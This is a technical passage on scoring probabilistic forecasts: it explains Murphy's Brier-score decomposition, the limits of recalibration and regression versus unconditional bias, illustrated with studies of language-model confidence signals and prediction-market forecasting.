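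Reliability and ECE measure the same gaps but weight them differently. A gap of 0.3 in a tenth of the cases and a gap of 0.03 in all of them both give an ECE of 0.03. Reliability is 0.009 for the large gap and 0.0009 for the small one.

### The residual inside a bin

Murphy's identity is exact when all the cases in a group have the same report. A tester who puts different reports into one bin has to use the bin's average report, and the terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. The full equation is

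Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − 2C

where V is the variance of the reports inside a bin and C is their covariance with the outcomes inside it, both averaged over the bins. V raises the score because reports scatter around the bin's average. C lowers it if, even inside a bin, higher reports go with more frequent events.

Suppose a tester merges the 0.7s and 0.9s of the running example into one bin. The merged bin holds 800 cases with an average report of 0.825, and 72.5% of them are correct. Reliability is still 0.008, but resolution falls from 0.0156 to 0.0081, so the three terms now combine to give 0.2175 instead of 0.210. The difference of 0.0075 reflects information in the reports that is lost when the bins are merged.

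Published decompositions also have such residuals. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports them as 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence in ten bins, but one set of its published figures leaves a residual of 0.017. That is larger than many of the differences in resolution that researchers want to detect, so they should report the residual with the decomposition. If a system reports only a few distinct probabilities, grouping forecasts by the exact probability reported avoids the problem.

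### What relabeling can repair

Recalibration replaces each report with another number, for example turning every 0.9 into 0.8. Replacing each report with the frequency of the event among cases given that report makes f equal to o everywhere, so the reliability term becomes zero.

Resolution cannot rise, and the proof is short. Resolution depends on which cases share a report and on how often the event happens among them, but not on the value of the report. If the new labels are all different, the groups stay the same and so does resolution. If two old reports receive the same new label, their groups merge. With weights w₁ and w₂ and frequencies o₁ and o₂, the merger lowers resolution by

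w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂) × (o₁ − o₂)²

which is never negative. No relabeling can split a group, because it has nothing but the old report to go on. For the merger of the 0.7s and 0.9s, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.3/0.8 × 0.2² = 0.0075, the amount the merged bin hid.

The best Brier score that any recalibration can achieve is therefore uncertainty minus resolution. In the running example this is 0.202, which raises the skill score from 0.035 to 0.07. Improving the score further requires better information about which of the model's answers are wrong. The limit applies to the true frequencies, so estimated resolution can still change slightly after recalibration if the cases fall into different bins.

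Experiments with real models show the same pattern. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* fitted an isotonic regression to the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, on trivia questions. On new questions from the same benchmark, the regression reduced ECE from 0.178 to 0.013 and the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.128, but AUROC stayed at 0.825. The same regression transferred poorly to three other benchmarks, where it left an average ECE of 0.274.

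People can change their calibration in a similar way. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. They practiced with predictions from a neural network that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw cautious probabilities, closer to 0.5 than the network's accuracy warranted. When this group later worked without the network, its average reliability had improved from 0.063 to 0.041. Its resolution rose by about 0.010, not clearly more than in the groups that had seen more extreme probabilities or plain labels. These participants seem mostly to have learned to use less extreme numbers.

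Resolution does not depend on the values of the reports, so it cannot show whether they point in the right direction. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, a classifier that is certain and always wrong has the highest possible resolution. Its reliability term and Brier score are both 1, and reversing its labels would make it perfect. High resolution therefore means that good probabilities could be recovered from the reports, but a user who takes the reports at face value may still do badly.

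### Refinement is more than one number

For a calibrated forecaster, resolution is the variance of the reports. Variance leaves out much of a distribution's shape, and *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* gives an example where the shape matters. System A reports 0 in a sixth of cases, 0.5 in two thirds and 1 in the remaining sixth. System B reports 0.21 in half of cases and 0.79 in the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a base rate of 0.5 and a resolution of 1/12.

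The choice between systems A and B depends on the user's threshold for acting. Suppose the user acts when the reported probability exceeds that threshold, and gains the difference. With a threshold of 0.25, the average gain per case is 0.292 with A and 0.269 with B. With a threshold of 0.5, A's gain falls to 0.083, below B's 0.144, because two thirds of A's reports equal the threshold and bring no gain.

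Sometimes every user does at least as well with one calibrated system as with another. This is true when the first system's reports are a mean-preserving spread of the second's, meaning that they split the second's reports into higher and lower ones with the same average. For example, a forecaster might learn to divide days with a 50% chance of rain into equal numbers of 30% and 70% days. Checking for this requires the histogram and the frequencies, so a tester has to publish them as well as the three terms of the decomposition.

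### The Qwen2.5 audit

A forecaster who always reports the base rate π has an ECE of zero, and one whose reports cluster near π can have an ECE almost as low. If those reports carry little information, the event frequency is close to π at every report, so the gaps between reports and frequencies are small. The gaps can be larger when a forecaster's reports are further from π.

Ghosh and colleagues found this pattern in an October 2026 audit with hypotheses registered in advance. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of questions: facts about popular subjects, facts about obscure ones, deliberately difficult facts, school arithmetic, and easier and harder competition mathematics. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, with 100 reserved for the final test.

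The researchers had predicted that agreement among ten sampled answers would be the best calibrated signal, followed by a probe and then stated confidence. But the pooled expected calibration errors, which ranged from 0.036 to 0.043, were statistically indistinguishable. Each signal was scored on a different set of questions, so a better comparison uses the 842 questions for which all three were available. The models answered 28% of these correctly.

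| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Reliability (10 bins) | Resolution (10 bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The signals rank in opposite orders by ECE and by Brier score. Agreement's reliability error is 0.006 higher than that of stated confidence, but its resolution is 0.032 higher, a difference about five times as large. Recalibration could also remove most of agreement's reliability error, whereas stated confidence has almost none. Even with perfect calibration, the Brier score of stated confidence would be no lower than about 0.17.

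The good ECE of stated confidence comes from answers in which the models chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", not from the 0–100 numbers, most of which were 90 or higher. Ghosh and colleagues mapped the labels to probabilities and then apparently recalibrated them separately for each combination of model and question set. Afterwards, stated confidence never exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations that supplied the 842 questions. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between the average report and the base rate, so if the 0–100 answers on these questions resembled those in the whole audit, their ECE would be at least 0.5. The result shows that recalibrated confidence can have an excellent ECE while carrying little information, and it should not reassure anyone about the numbers that models actually state.

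The audit also compared three ways of asking for confidence: the 0–100 number, the five labels, and the bet in which a model could answer or pass. If all three measured the same thing, they would rank questions similarly. Ghosh and colleagues had required rank correlations of at least 0.60. They found 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to answer, and −0.07 between numbers and the choice to answer. This may be partly because so many numbers were close to 100, which left little to rank. Even so, a reliability curve describes a model with a particular prompt, so a tester who changes the wording has to measure it again.

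Ghosh and colleagues compared the probe with a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question. At the layer where the probe first became informative, it did no better than the classifier in 12 of 24 combinations, including 9 of the 11 that tested factual recall. The probe's resolution may therefore come from detecting that a question belongs to a difficult type, which is useful for prediction but is weaker evidence that the model has any access to its own knowledge. The informative layers came earlier for factual recall (on average 7% of the way through the network) than for reasoning (28%).

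These results all come from one family of small models that is now old. Ghosh and colleagues planned to use 2,000 questions per combination but used 500, and the matched comparison covers only 10 of the 30 combinations. The automatic grader also rejected some correct mathematical answers because of their formatting. Larger models' stated confidence may be more informative, so the ranking of the three signals needs new measurements. A less informative signal can get a better ECE with any model, because the arithmetic is the same.

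### Probes against stated confidence in reasoning models

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, from September 2026, compared a probe with the numbers that reasoning models state, without recalibrating those numbers first. The models were Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Each answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual benchmarks ten times. The probe used the activations after the model had finished reasoning and before it wrote its answer. Unlike the probe in the Qwen2.5 audit, it learned to predict correctness, from about 10,000 answers to training questions from TriviaQA, one of the four benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

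| Benchmark (share correct) | Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (0.73) | Stated | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| | Probe | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions (0.27) | Stated | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.455 |
| | Probe | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.097 |
| NQ-open (0.44) | Stated | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | 0.416 |
| | Probe | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.177 |
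| SimpleQA (0.07) | Stated | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 |
| | Probe | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

Here stated confidence has worse calibration and resolution than the probe. On EntityQuestions, most of its Brier score is calibration error, which relabeling could remove if the tester had outcomes from that benchmark. But its resolution is less than half the probe's, and relabeling would not change that. The uncertainty term differs slightly between the two rows for each benchmark because the model sometimes failed to state a usable number, as it did for 28% of its answers on NQ-open.

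Brier scores are hard to interpret without the uncertainty term, as the SimpleQA rows show. The probe's score of 0.076 on SimpleQA is the lowest in the table because the model is almost always wrong there. Always reporting the base rate would have scored 0.061, so the probe's skill score is about −0.25. Its resolution is close to zero.

Training the model can make its stated confidence reflect the better information in its activations. The researchers replaced the stated confidence in sampled answers with the probe's score, then trained the base version of the same model on those answers. On TriviaQA, the new model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.928, up from 0.825, and a Brier score of 0.092. This is consistent with the limit on relabeling, because training changes which cases receive the same report.

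Most of the probe's resolution comes from separating questions the model can answer from those it cannot. When distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC on Qwen3-14B was only 0.65. On multiple-choice questions where the model picked the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average estimate was still 0.67.

### Self-assessments other than confidence

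A model can rate more than its confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions: confidence, effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to their goals. We can treat these ratings as signals by checking whether higher ratings go with more errors, without having to believe that a model experiences effort.

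With its scale reversed so that low effort predicted success, effort had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution of all seven, averaged over the models, on both standard and hard tasks. Ability came second overall. Confidence had reasonable resolution but a much larger calibration error. Pleasantness also had a low calibration error, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues traced to ratings that stayed close to the mean, but it predicted correctness poorly. The Qwen2.5 audit showed the same pattern.

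The result for resolution is more secure than the one for calibration. A rating of 3 out of 10 for effort is not a probability, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to standardize the ratings before comparing them with accuracy. A different conversion would give a different calibration error. Resolution depends much less on the conversion because it is calculated from how often answers are correct at each rating. Effort ratings were most useful for reasoning tasks, while ratings of confidence and ability more often did best on recall of facts.

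With little effort, a tester could ask an AI system for several ratings of each answer, fit a probability to each rating on one set of answers, and compare the ratings' resolutions on another set.

### Forecasts of real events

A model cannot have memorized the answers to questions about future events, and a market or an official result settles the outcome. The published decompositions cover models from 2025 and earlier, so they are more useful for learning how to read such results than for judging how well the newest systems forecast.

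*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models and two Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on the outcomes of events. Half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024 and half on or after June 30, 2025. The models received only the question, without news or market prices, and returned a probability. On the later questions, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Always reporting the base rate would have scored about 0.216, so their skill scores were roughly 0.11 to 0.15. The larger Qwen model's score was indistinguishable from the base rate's, and the smaller model's was worse.

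Li and colleagues decomposed the scores for Claude Opus, without saying which of the two versions they used:

| Questions resolved | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| From June 30, 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

The Brier score is better on the later questions, which is surprising, since the model is less likely to have seen their outcomes in training. The score improved by 0.014 only because the uncertainty term in the decomposition fell by 0.018. Calibration improved by 0.011, but resolution fell by 0.014. Despite the better Brier score, the model did slightly worse relative to the base rate, with a skill score of 0.10 instead of 0.11.

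The changes in reliability and resolution are uncertain because the intervals for the two periods overlap. The split between the periods is also imperfect. Three of the four Claude models have training cutoffs after June 2025, the latest in January 2026, so their training data may include some of the later outcomes.

Results from KalshiBench, an older benchmark, are a reason for caution in interpreting the probabilities that models report. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, all resolved after October 1, 2025. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than always forecasting the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.227. Its published reliability data give a reliability of 0.020, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.241. With 300 questions in ten bins, chance adds about 0.007 each to reliability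 and resolution, so both true values are probably somewhat lower.

GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, had a Brier score of 0.433. The same calculation gives a reliability of 0.194 and a resolution of only 0.004. These are very poor scores, but they are hard to reconcile with the model's answers. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and for the probability of "yes". Only one of the 300 probabilities was below 0.5, so if they were all probabilities of "yes", the model would have favored "yes" 299 times and been right on 41% of the questions. Nel reports that 65% of its answers were right. The model probably answered "no" to many questions and gave its confidence in that answer, which was then scored as the probability of "yes". Three of the other models show a smaller mismatch of the same kind. These models' poor scores may be due more to this mix-up than to the quality of their forecasts.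 Checking the histogram would have revealed the problem.

Prophet Arena gave models news reports and current market prices along with each question. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) evaluated forecasts for 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.187 and 0.069 for the market prices. Llama-4-Scout also had a lower ECE than the market, at 0.060, but its Brier score was 0.219. Uncertainty cannot explain the difference because the questions were the same, and miscalibration large enough to explain it would probably have produced a higher ECE. Llama-4-Scout almost certainly had lower resolution, even though it could see the market's price.

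Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, built a benchmark around this kind of comparison with a market. When an agent and the market forecast the same questions, uncertainty cancels, and the agent's lead in Brier score has two sources:

lead = (agent's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's reliability − agent's reliability)

An agent can beat the market by sorting events better or by being better calibrated. The scores published so far come from a simulation in which the names of real models are only placeholders, so they are not evidence about any model. They do illustrate the method. Each simulated agent made about 350 forecasts, in 50 rounds of seven questions:

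| Simulated forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with better resolution | 0.0107 | 0.0653 | 0.1945 |
| Agent with better calibration | 0.0051 | 0.0587 | 0.1960 |
| Market | 0.0079 | 0.0581 | 0.1995 |
| Random numbers | 0.0959 | 0.0091 | 0.3384 |

The two agents have nearly the same lead over the market, but for different reasons. Recalibration would help the one with better resolution and do little for the other. Neither lead is statistically significant, probably because chance can produce differences this large in measured resolution. The random numbers in the table have no true resolution, so their 0.0091 is entirely due to chance, yet it is larger than the best agent's 0.0072 lead over the market in resolution. The residual inside bins also matters at this scale. Another simulated agent led the market by 0.0041 in Brier score, but its binned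 terms account for only 0.0010 of that.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many forecasts are needed to detect an agent's real lead over the market. They assume balanced outcomes, independent questions and an agent that typically differs from the market by 0.15. For an 80% chance of detection, a lead of 0.02 then requires about 350 forecasts, and a lead of 0.01 requires about 1,400. Under the same assumptions, a lead of 0.003, the size of GPT-5's lead over the market in Prophet Arena, would require about 15,000.

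## Measuring regression bias

ECE and the reliability term do not depend on the direction of the gaps between reports and event frequencies. A system whose reports are all too high can therefore have the same scores as one whose reports are right on average but too spread out, although the two need different corrections.

### Two forecasters with identical scores

Suppose two forecasters predict an event that happens 60% of the time. Each reports two different probabilities equally often, and the event happens after 70% of the higher reports and 50% of the lower ones. The "high" forecaster reports 0.8 and 0.6, and the "wide" forecaster reports 0.8 and 0.4.

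| | High forecaster | Wide forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Report when the event frequency is 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Report when the event frequency is 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average report | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reliability | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both of the high forecaster's reports are 0.1 above the event frequencies, so subtracting 0.1 corrects them. The wide forecaster's average report equals the base rate of 0.6, but its reports are 0.4 apart and the frequencies are only 0.2 apart. Halving each report's distance from 0.6 corrects this, turning 0.8 into 0.7 and 0.4 into 0.5.

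Applying each forecaster's repair to the other makes both forecasters worse. Subtracting 0.1 from the wide forecaster's reports raises its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.25. Halving the spread of the high forecaster's reports around their average raises that forecaster's score to 0.2425.

The high forecaster has only unconditional bias, which is the gap between the average report and the base rate. Regression bias arises when reports vary too much or too little given how strongly they correlate with outcomes, and it is the wide forecaster's only bias.

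### Murphy's split of the skill score

Murphy (1988) separated these two errors by splitting the skill score. The derivation starts from the Brier score, which is the average of (f − x)². Any average square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

Brier score = (mean f − π)² + s_f² + s_x² − 2 r s_f s_x

where s_f and s_x are the standard deviations of reports and outcomes, and r is the correlation between them. For outcomes of 0 and 1, s_x² is π(1 − π), the uncertainty term. Dividing the Brier score by it and subtracting the result from 1 gives the skill score:

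skill = 2r(s_f/s_x) − (s_f/s_x)² − ((mean f − π)/s_x)²

Completing the square in the first two terms gives Murphy's result:

skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_x)² − ((mean f − π)/s_x)²

The term r² is the potential skill, the score the reports would get without either bias. The next term is the regression bias, which is zero when s_f = r s_x, so reports that correlate 0.3 with outcomes should have 0.3 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. The last term is the unconditional bias, squared and scaled.

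Both forecasters in the example have an r of 0.204 and a potential skill of 0.042. Unconditional bias cancels all of the high forecaster's potential skill, and regression bias cancels all of the wide forecaster's, so both have a skill score of exactly zero.

Murphy called the two errors conditional and unconditional bias. Stewart and Lusk kept those names in *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (1994) and listed five other components, including how predictable the environment is and how reliably the forecaster processes information. The software package climpred, which verifies climate forecasts, still uses the names. "Regression bias" is more specific than "conditional bias", because a report's error can depend on the report in ways that the regression bias term does not measure.

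Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, examined forecasts of atmospheric pressure patterns one to ten days ahead. Beyond about four days, actual skill was considerably below potential skill, mainly because of regression bias. The forecasts still contained detailed weather features that were unpredictable at that range. A language model has the same problem if it assigns probabilities of 0.95 to one answer and 0.55 to another when the evidence barely separates them.

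### The split applied to the running example

In the running example of 1,000 answers, the average report is 0.76 and the base rate is 0.68. The standard deviations are 0.156 for reports and 0.466 for outcomes, and the correlation is 0.264. The split is therefore

skill = 0.069 − 0.005 − 0.029 = 0.035

The forecasts lose half of their potential skill, mostly because the reported probabilities are too high on average. Multiplying the two bias terms by s_x² puts them on the scale of the reliability term, which was 0.0080. Unconditional bias accounts for 0.0064 of that, and regression bias for 0.0011. The remaining 0.0005 comes from event frequencies that do not lie on a straight line.

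The slope of that line is easier to interpret than the regression-bias term. It is the slope of a regression of the outcome on the report:

slope = r s_x / s_f = covariance of f and x / s_f²

The regression bias is zero when the slope is 1. The reports are too far apart if the slope is below 1 and too close together if it is above 1. The high forecaster's slope is 1 and the wide forecaster's is 0.5. In the running example, the slope is 0.79, so the share of correct answers rises by about 0.08 when the report rises by 0.10.

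Subtracting 0.08 from every report would lower the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.2036, but it would turn the reports of 0.5, which were right half the time, into 0.42. Using the full regression line, 0.082 + 0.787f, would change the three reported values to 0.79, 0.63 and 0.48 and lower the score to 0.2025, close to 0.202, the lowest score possible with any relabeling.

Reports should vary less than outcomes unless they predict the outcomes perfectly. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* correctly includes equal variances among the conditions for a perfect forecast, but a forecaster whose reports correlate imperfectly with outcomes should not aim for that condition alone. Stretching the running example's reports until they varied as much as the outcomes would raise the Brier score to 0.327 and push some of the "probabilities" above 1.

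The slope also needs more data than the average gap does. Its standard error is roughly

standard error of slope = √(residual variance) / (s_f √n)

In the running example, the standard error of the slope is 0.45/(0.156 × 31.6) = 0.09, so a 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.61 to 0.97 and barely excludes 1. The average gap of 0.08 has a standard error of only 0.014, so it is clearly different from zero. If nearly all of a model's reports were between 0.9 and 1, s_f might be 0.03. With similar residual variance, the standard error of the slope would then be almost 0.5, and we would learn very little about regression bias from 1,000 answers.

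### Regressing the outcome on the report, or the report on the outcome

One can also regress the report on the outcome. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, built a decomposition of the Brier score around this regression:

Brier score = s_x² + s_f² + (mean f − π)² − 2 × covariance of f and x

covariance of f and x = (f₁ − f₀) π(1 − π)

Here f₁ is the average report when the event happens, and f₀ is the average report when it does not. The difference f₁ − f₀ is the slope from regressing the report on the outcome. In the running example, the average report is 0.788 for correct answers and 0.700 for wrong ones, so the slope is only 0.088.

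The slopes 0.79 and 0.088 come from the same thousand answers, and their product is r². For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the slope of the outcome on the report is 1, so the slope of the report on the outcome is r². With an r² of 0.07, calibrated reports would average only 0.07 higher when the event happened than when it did not. A small difference between f₁ and f₀ therefore shows that the reports carry little information, not that they aren't extreme enough.

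Yates illustrated the decomposition with forecasts of 20 college basketball games by 38 students and faculty members. The home team won 13 of the games. Yates published the terms for the best forecaster, one near the middle and the worst, which are enough to compute Murphy's split. For the best forecaster, the terms add up only if one figure is treated as the total variance of the reports instead of the minimum variance.

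| Forecaster | Potential skill | Regression bias | Unconditional bias | Skill | Slope of outcome on report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.353 | 0.015 | 0.112 | 0.23 | 1.26 |
| Near the middle | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.099 | −0.07 | 1.11 |
| Worst | 0.014 | 0.573 | 0.061 | −0.62 | −0.18 |

All three forecasters underestimated the home team's chances. This was the main problem for the forecaster near the middle, who rarely made extreme forecasts. The worst forecaster often made extreme forecasts despite having no ability to tell which games the home team would win. Each forecaster predicted only 20 games, so these examples don't reliably measure anyone's skill.

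Yates also found that the variance of the reports averaged 10 to 11 times the minimum needed for the observed difference between f₁ and f₀, and saw this as excessive scatter. But for any single forecaster, that ratio equals 1/r², where r is the correlation between reports and outcomes, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a high ratio. The slope of the outcome on the report shows whether the reports are too spread out.

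*Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) decomposes the difference between two systems' Brier scores into mean bias, dispersion of the reports, and alignment with outcomes. The high forecaster is worse than the wide one by 0.01 on mean bias and 0.02 on alignment, but better by 0.03 on dispersion, so their Brier scores are equal. Both forecasters rank the cases identically, and the wide one has better alignment only because it uses more extreme numbers. This is why Murphy's decomposition uses the correlation instead.

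### How random error looks like both overconfidence and underconfidence

Psychologists once had conflicting evidence about human judgment. People seemed underconfident in studies that averaged their judgments for each true probability, but overconfident in studies that measured how often events happened for each judged probability. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalyzed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced the pattern with a model in which people's reports are their true judgments plus random error.

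An invented example shows how this happens. Half of all events have a true chance of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1), and the other half have a true chance of 0.1. A forecaster knows the true odds, but random error multiplies or divides the odds it reports by 9, with equal probability. The forecaster therefore reports 0.99 (odds of 81 to 1) or 0.5 (even odds) for an event with a chance of 0.9, and 0.5 or 0.01 for an event with a chance of 0.1.

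When the forecaster reports 0.99, the event happens 90% of the time, so the forecaster looks overconfident. But the average report for events with a 90% chance is 0.74, which makes the same forecaster look underconfident.

A user who has only the report should group the cases by report. The correct adjustment changes 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.01 to 0.1, so moving the reports further from 0.5 to correct the apparent underconfidence would make them worse. But if the forecaster judges each event many times with independent errors, the average report for an event with a 90% chance is 0.74, and that average should be raised to 0.9.

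This may be why *AIA Forecaster* (2025), whose system averages several language-model forecasts, recommends making the average more extreme. The system multiplies the log odds of the average, ln(f/(1 − f)), by √3 (about 1.73), which turns an average of 0.70 into 0.81. The largest improvements in Brier score came from averages between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8. A correction fitted to single reports may therefore be wrong for averages of the same model's reports, and a tester who changes the number of reports averaged should refit it.

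Random error can also raise average confidence when a model reports its confidence only in the answer it chooses. Suppose a question has two answers that are equally likely to be correct, and the model's estimates, which add up to 1, are each off by 0.2 in a random direction. One answer gets 0.7 and the other 0.3, and the model chooses the one with 0.7. It will be right half the time, so its stated confidence is always 0.2 too high, even though its estimate for any given answer is correct on average. Average confidence above accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model systematically overestimates probabilities.

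Harvey (1997) objected that those who explain overconfidence as a regression effect seem to use "overconfidence" differently from the psychologists who first studied it. The distinction matters for explaining the source of the error and for choosing between averaging and retraining. It matters less to a user with a single report of 0.99, because events with that report happen 90% of the time either way.

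### How much AI overconfidence is random error?

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier. The models' average confidence was 88%, but their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people often are. Michael and colleagues explain this hard-easy effect as regression to the mean, which they say occurs because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy.

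One of their tests, LifeEval, lets us check that explanation because the true probabilities are known. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers computed the true probability from US life tables. On the hardest questions, which had a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

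Random error is not enough to explain these figures. The researchers set the margin, so symmetric errors would cancel in the average for each margin. Errors cannot be symmetric when the true probability is near 0 or 1, and this pulls averages toward the middle, as in the example with odds. But the errors would have to be very large to raise an average from 9.6% to 34.2%. Between the hardest and easiest margins, the average report rose by 46 percentage points while the true probability rose by 82, so the models, taken together, adjusted their confidence too little for the difficulty of the question.

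The average covers models that differ greatly. The five reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5% and an average true probability of 54.2%, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two. The other six models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average true probability of 52.8%, with a correlation of 0.48. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, gave almost the same confidence however hard the question was.

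Asking the same question several times is another way to test for random error. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) took five forecasts from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on each of 965 questions about news events. Using the median of the five instead of a single forecast improved the Brier score from 0.1867 to 0.1788 and AUROC from 0.729 to 0.742. ECE fell only from 0.110 to 0.107, though it should have fallen sharply if variation between samples had caused most of the miscalibration.

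Turtel and colleagues then trained copies of the model on resolved questions, using a different scoring rule as the reward for each copy. ECE for single forecasts fell to between 0.04 and 0.10. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each copy's improvement came from less bias, more information and less noise. With all five forecasts pooled, the reduction in bias lowered the Brier score by 4% to 7% of its original value. The effect of changes in noise ranged from a 2.6% improvement in the score to a 1.6% worsening. The original model's errors therefore seem to have been more systematic than random, although these estimates depend on the statistical model and the main comparison used only one training run per scoring rule.

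Resampling cannot remove an error that a model repeats in every sample. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted whether learners would get individual steps of a problem right. Its predictions were too high by an average of 0.325 with a simple prompt and 0.468 with more context. They correlated with the outcomes at 0.03 and 0.10, respectively, but repeated runs correlated with each other at about 0.77. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25, so the unconditional bias lowered skill by at least 0.42 with the simple prompt and 0.88 with more context. The potential skill was at most 0.01. Averaging repeated predictions would have made little difference.

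Random error also fits poorly with the finding in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) that models became more overconfident as they became less certain. The paper interprets this as a Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves most. If certainty means the confidence a model states, random error should produce the opposite pattern, because it inflates the highest reports most. The finding looks more like unconditional bias combined with a slope above 1.

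These results suggest that random error accounts for some AI overconfidence but not most of it. They come mainly from older models, and reasoning models did much better in LifeEval, so the balance may differ for current systems. A tester can check this by taking several reports for each case and comparing the slope for single reports with the slope for their averages.

Unequal noise can also make comparisons between topics misleading. *Regressive Judgment*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, explains that systematic biases arise when regression affects some targets more than others. If a model's reports on medical questions are noisier than its reports on legal ones, it may look more overconfident about medicine even if it has no particular tendency to overrate its medical knowledge.

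### Errors that do not follow a straight line

Murphy's split uses only averages, variances and a correlation, so it can detect only the part of miscalibration that follows a straight line. Suppose a system uses three reports equally often:

| Report | Event frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The average report equals the base rate of 0.5, and the slope of the outcome on the report is exactly 1, so both bias terms are zero. The reports are still miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.13 and a reliability term of 0.02. The skill score is 0.24, which equals the "potential" skill, the highest score that a linear correction can achieve. Replacing each report with the frequency of the event when that report was given would raise the score to 0.32. This is resolution divided by uncertainty, the highest score that any relabeling can achieve, and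 it is never lower than the potential skill.

A tester should therefore check the reliability curve before relying on the slope, or compare the reliability term with the sum of the two biases, each multiplied by s_x². Here the biases explain none of the reliability term of 0.02, whereas in the running example they explain 94% of the term.

### Slopes on the log-odds scale

Medical researchers usually fit a line to log odds instead of probabilities. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) gives the standard model:

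log odds of the event = α + β × log odds of the report

A calibrated system has α = 0 and β = 1. As with the linear slope, a β below 1 means the reports are too extreme. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* fits a model of this kind to people's judgments and calls the two errors over-extremity and over-prediction.

The two scales can give somewhat different slopes for the same reports. The wide forecaster has a β of 0.47, close to its linear slope of 0.5. The high forecaster has a linear slope of exactly 1 but a β of 0.86, because subtracting 0.1 from a probability changes the log odds more at 0.8 than at 0.6. Testers who publish a slope should state which scale they used.

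When the slope differs from 1, the intercept α is the log odds of the event at a report of 0.5, not a measure of average bias. The clinical paper treats a positive α as a sign that predictions are too low overall, but the wide forecaster has an α of 0.19 even though its average report is exactly right. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the intercept separately, with the slope fixed at 1. The wide forecaster's intercept is then 0, and the high forecaster's is −0.47.

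### Matching repairs to faults

The average gap, the slope and the shape of the reliability curve together indicate which correction to try:

| Fault | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional bias | Average report differs from the base rate; slope near 1 | Shift all reports by the gap |
| Regression bias, reports too far apart | Slope below 1 | Shrink reports toward the base rate |
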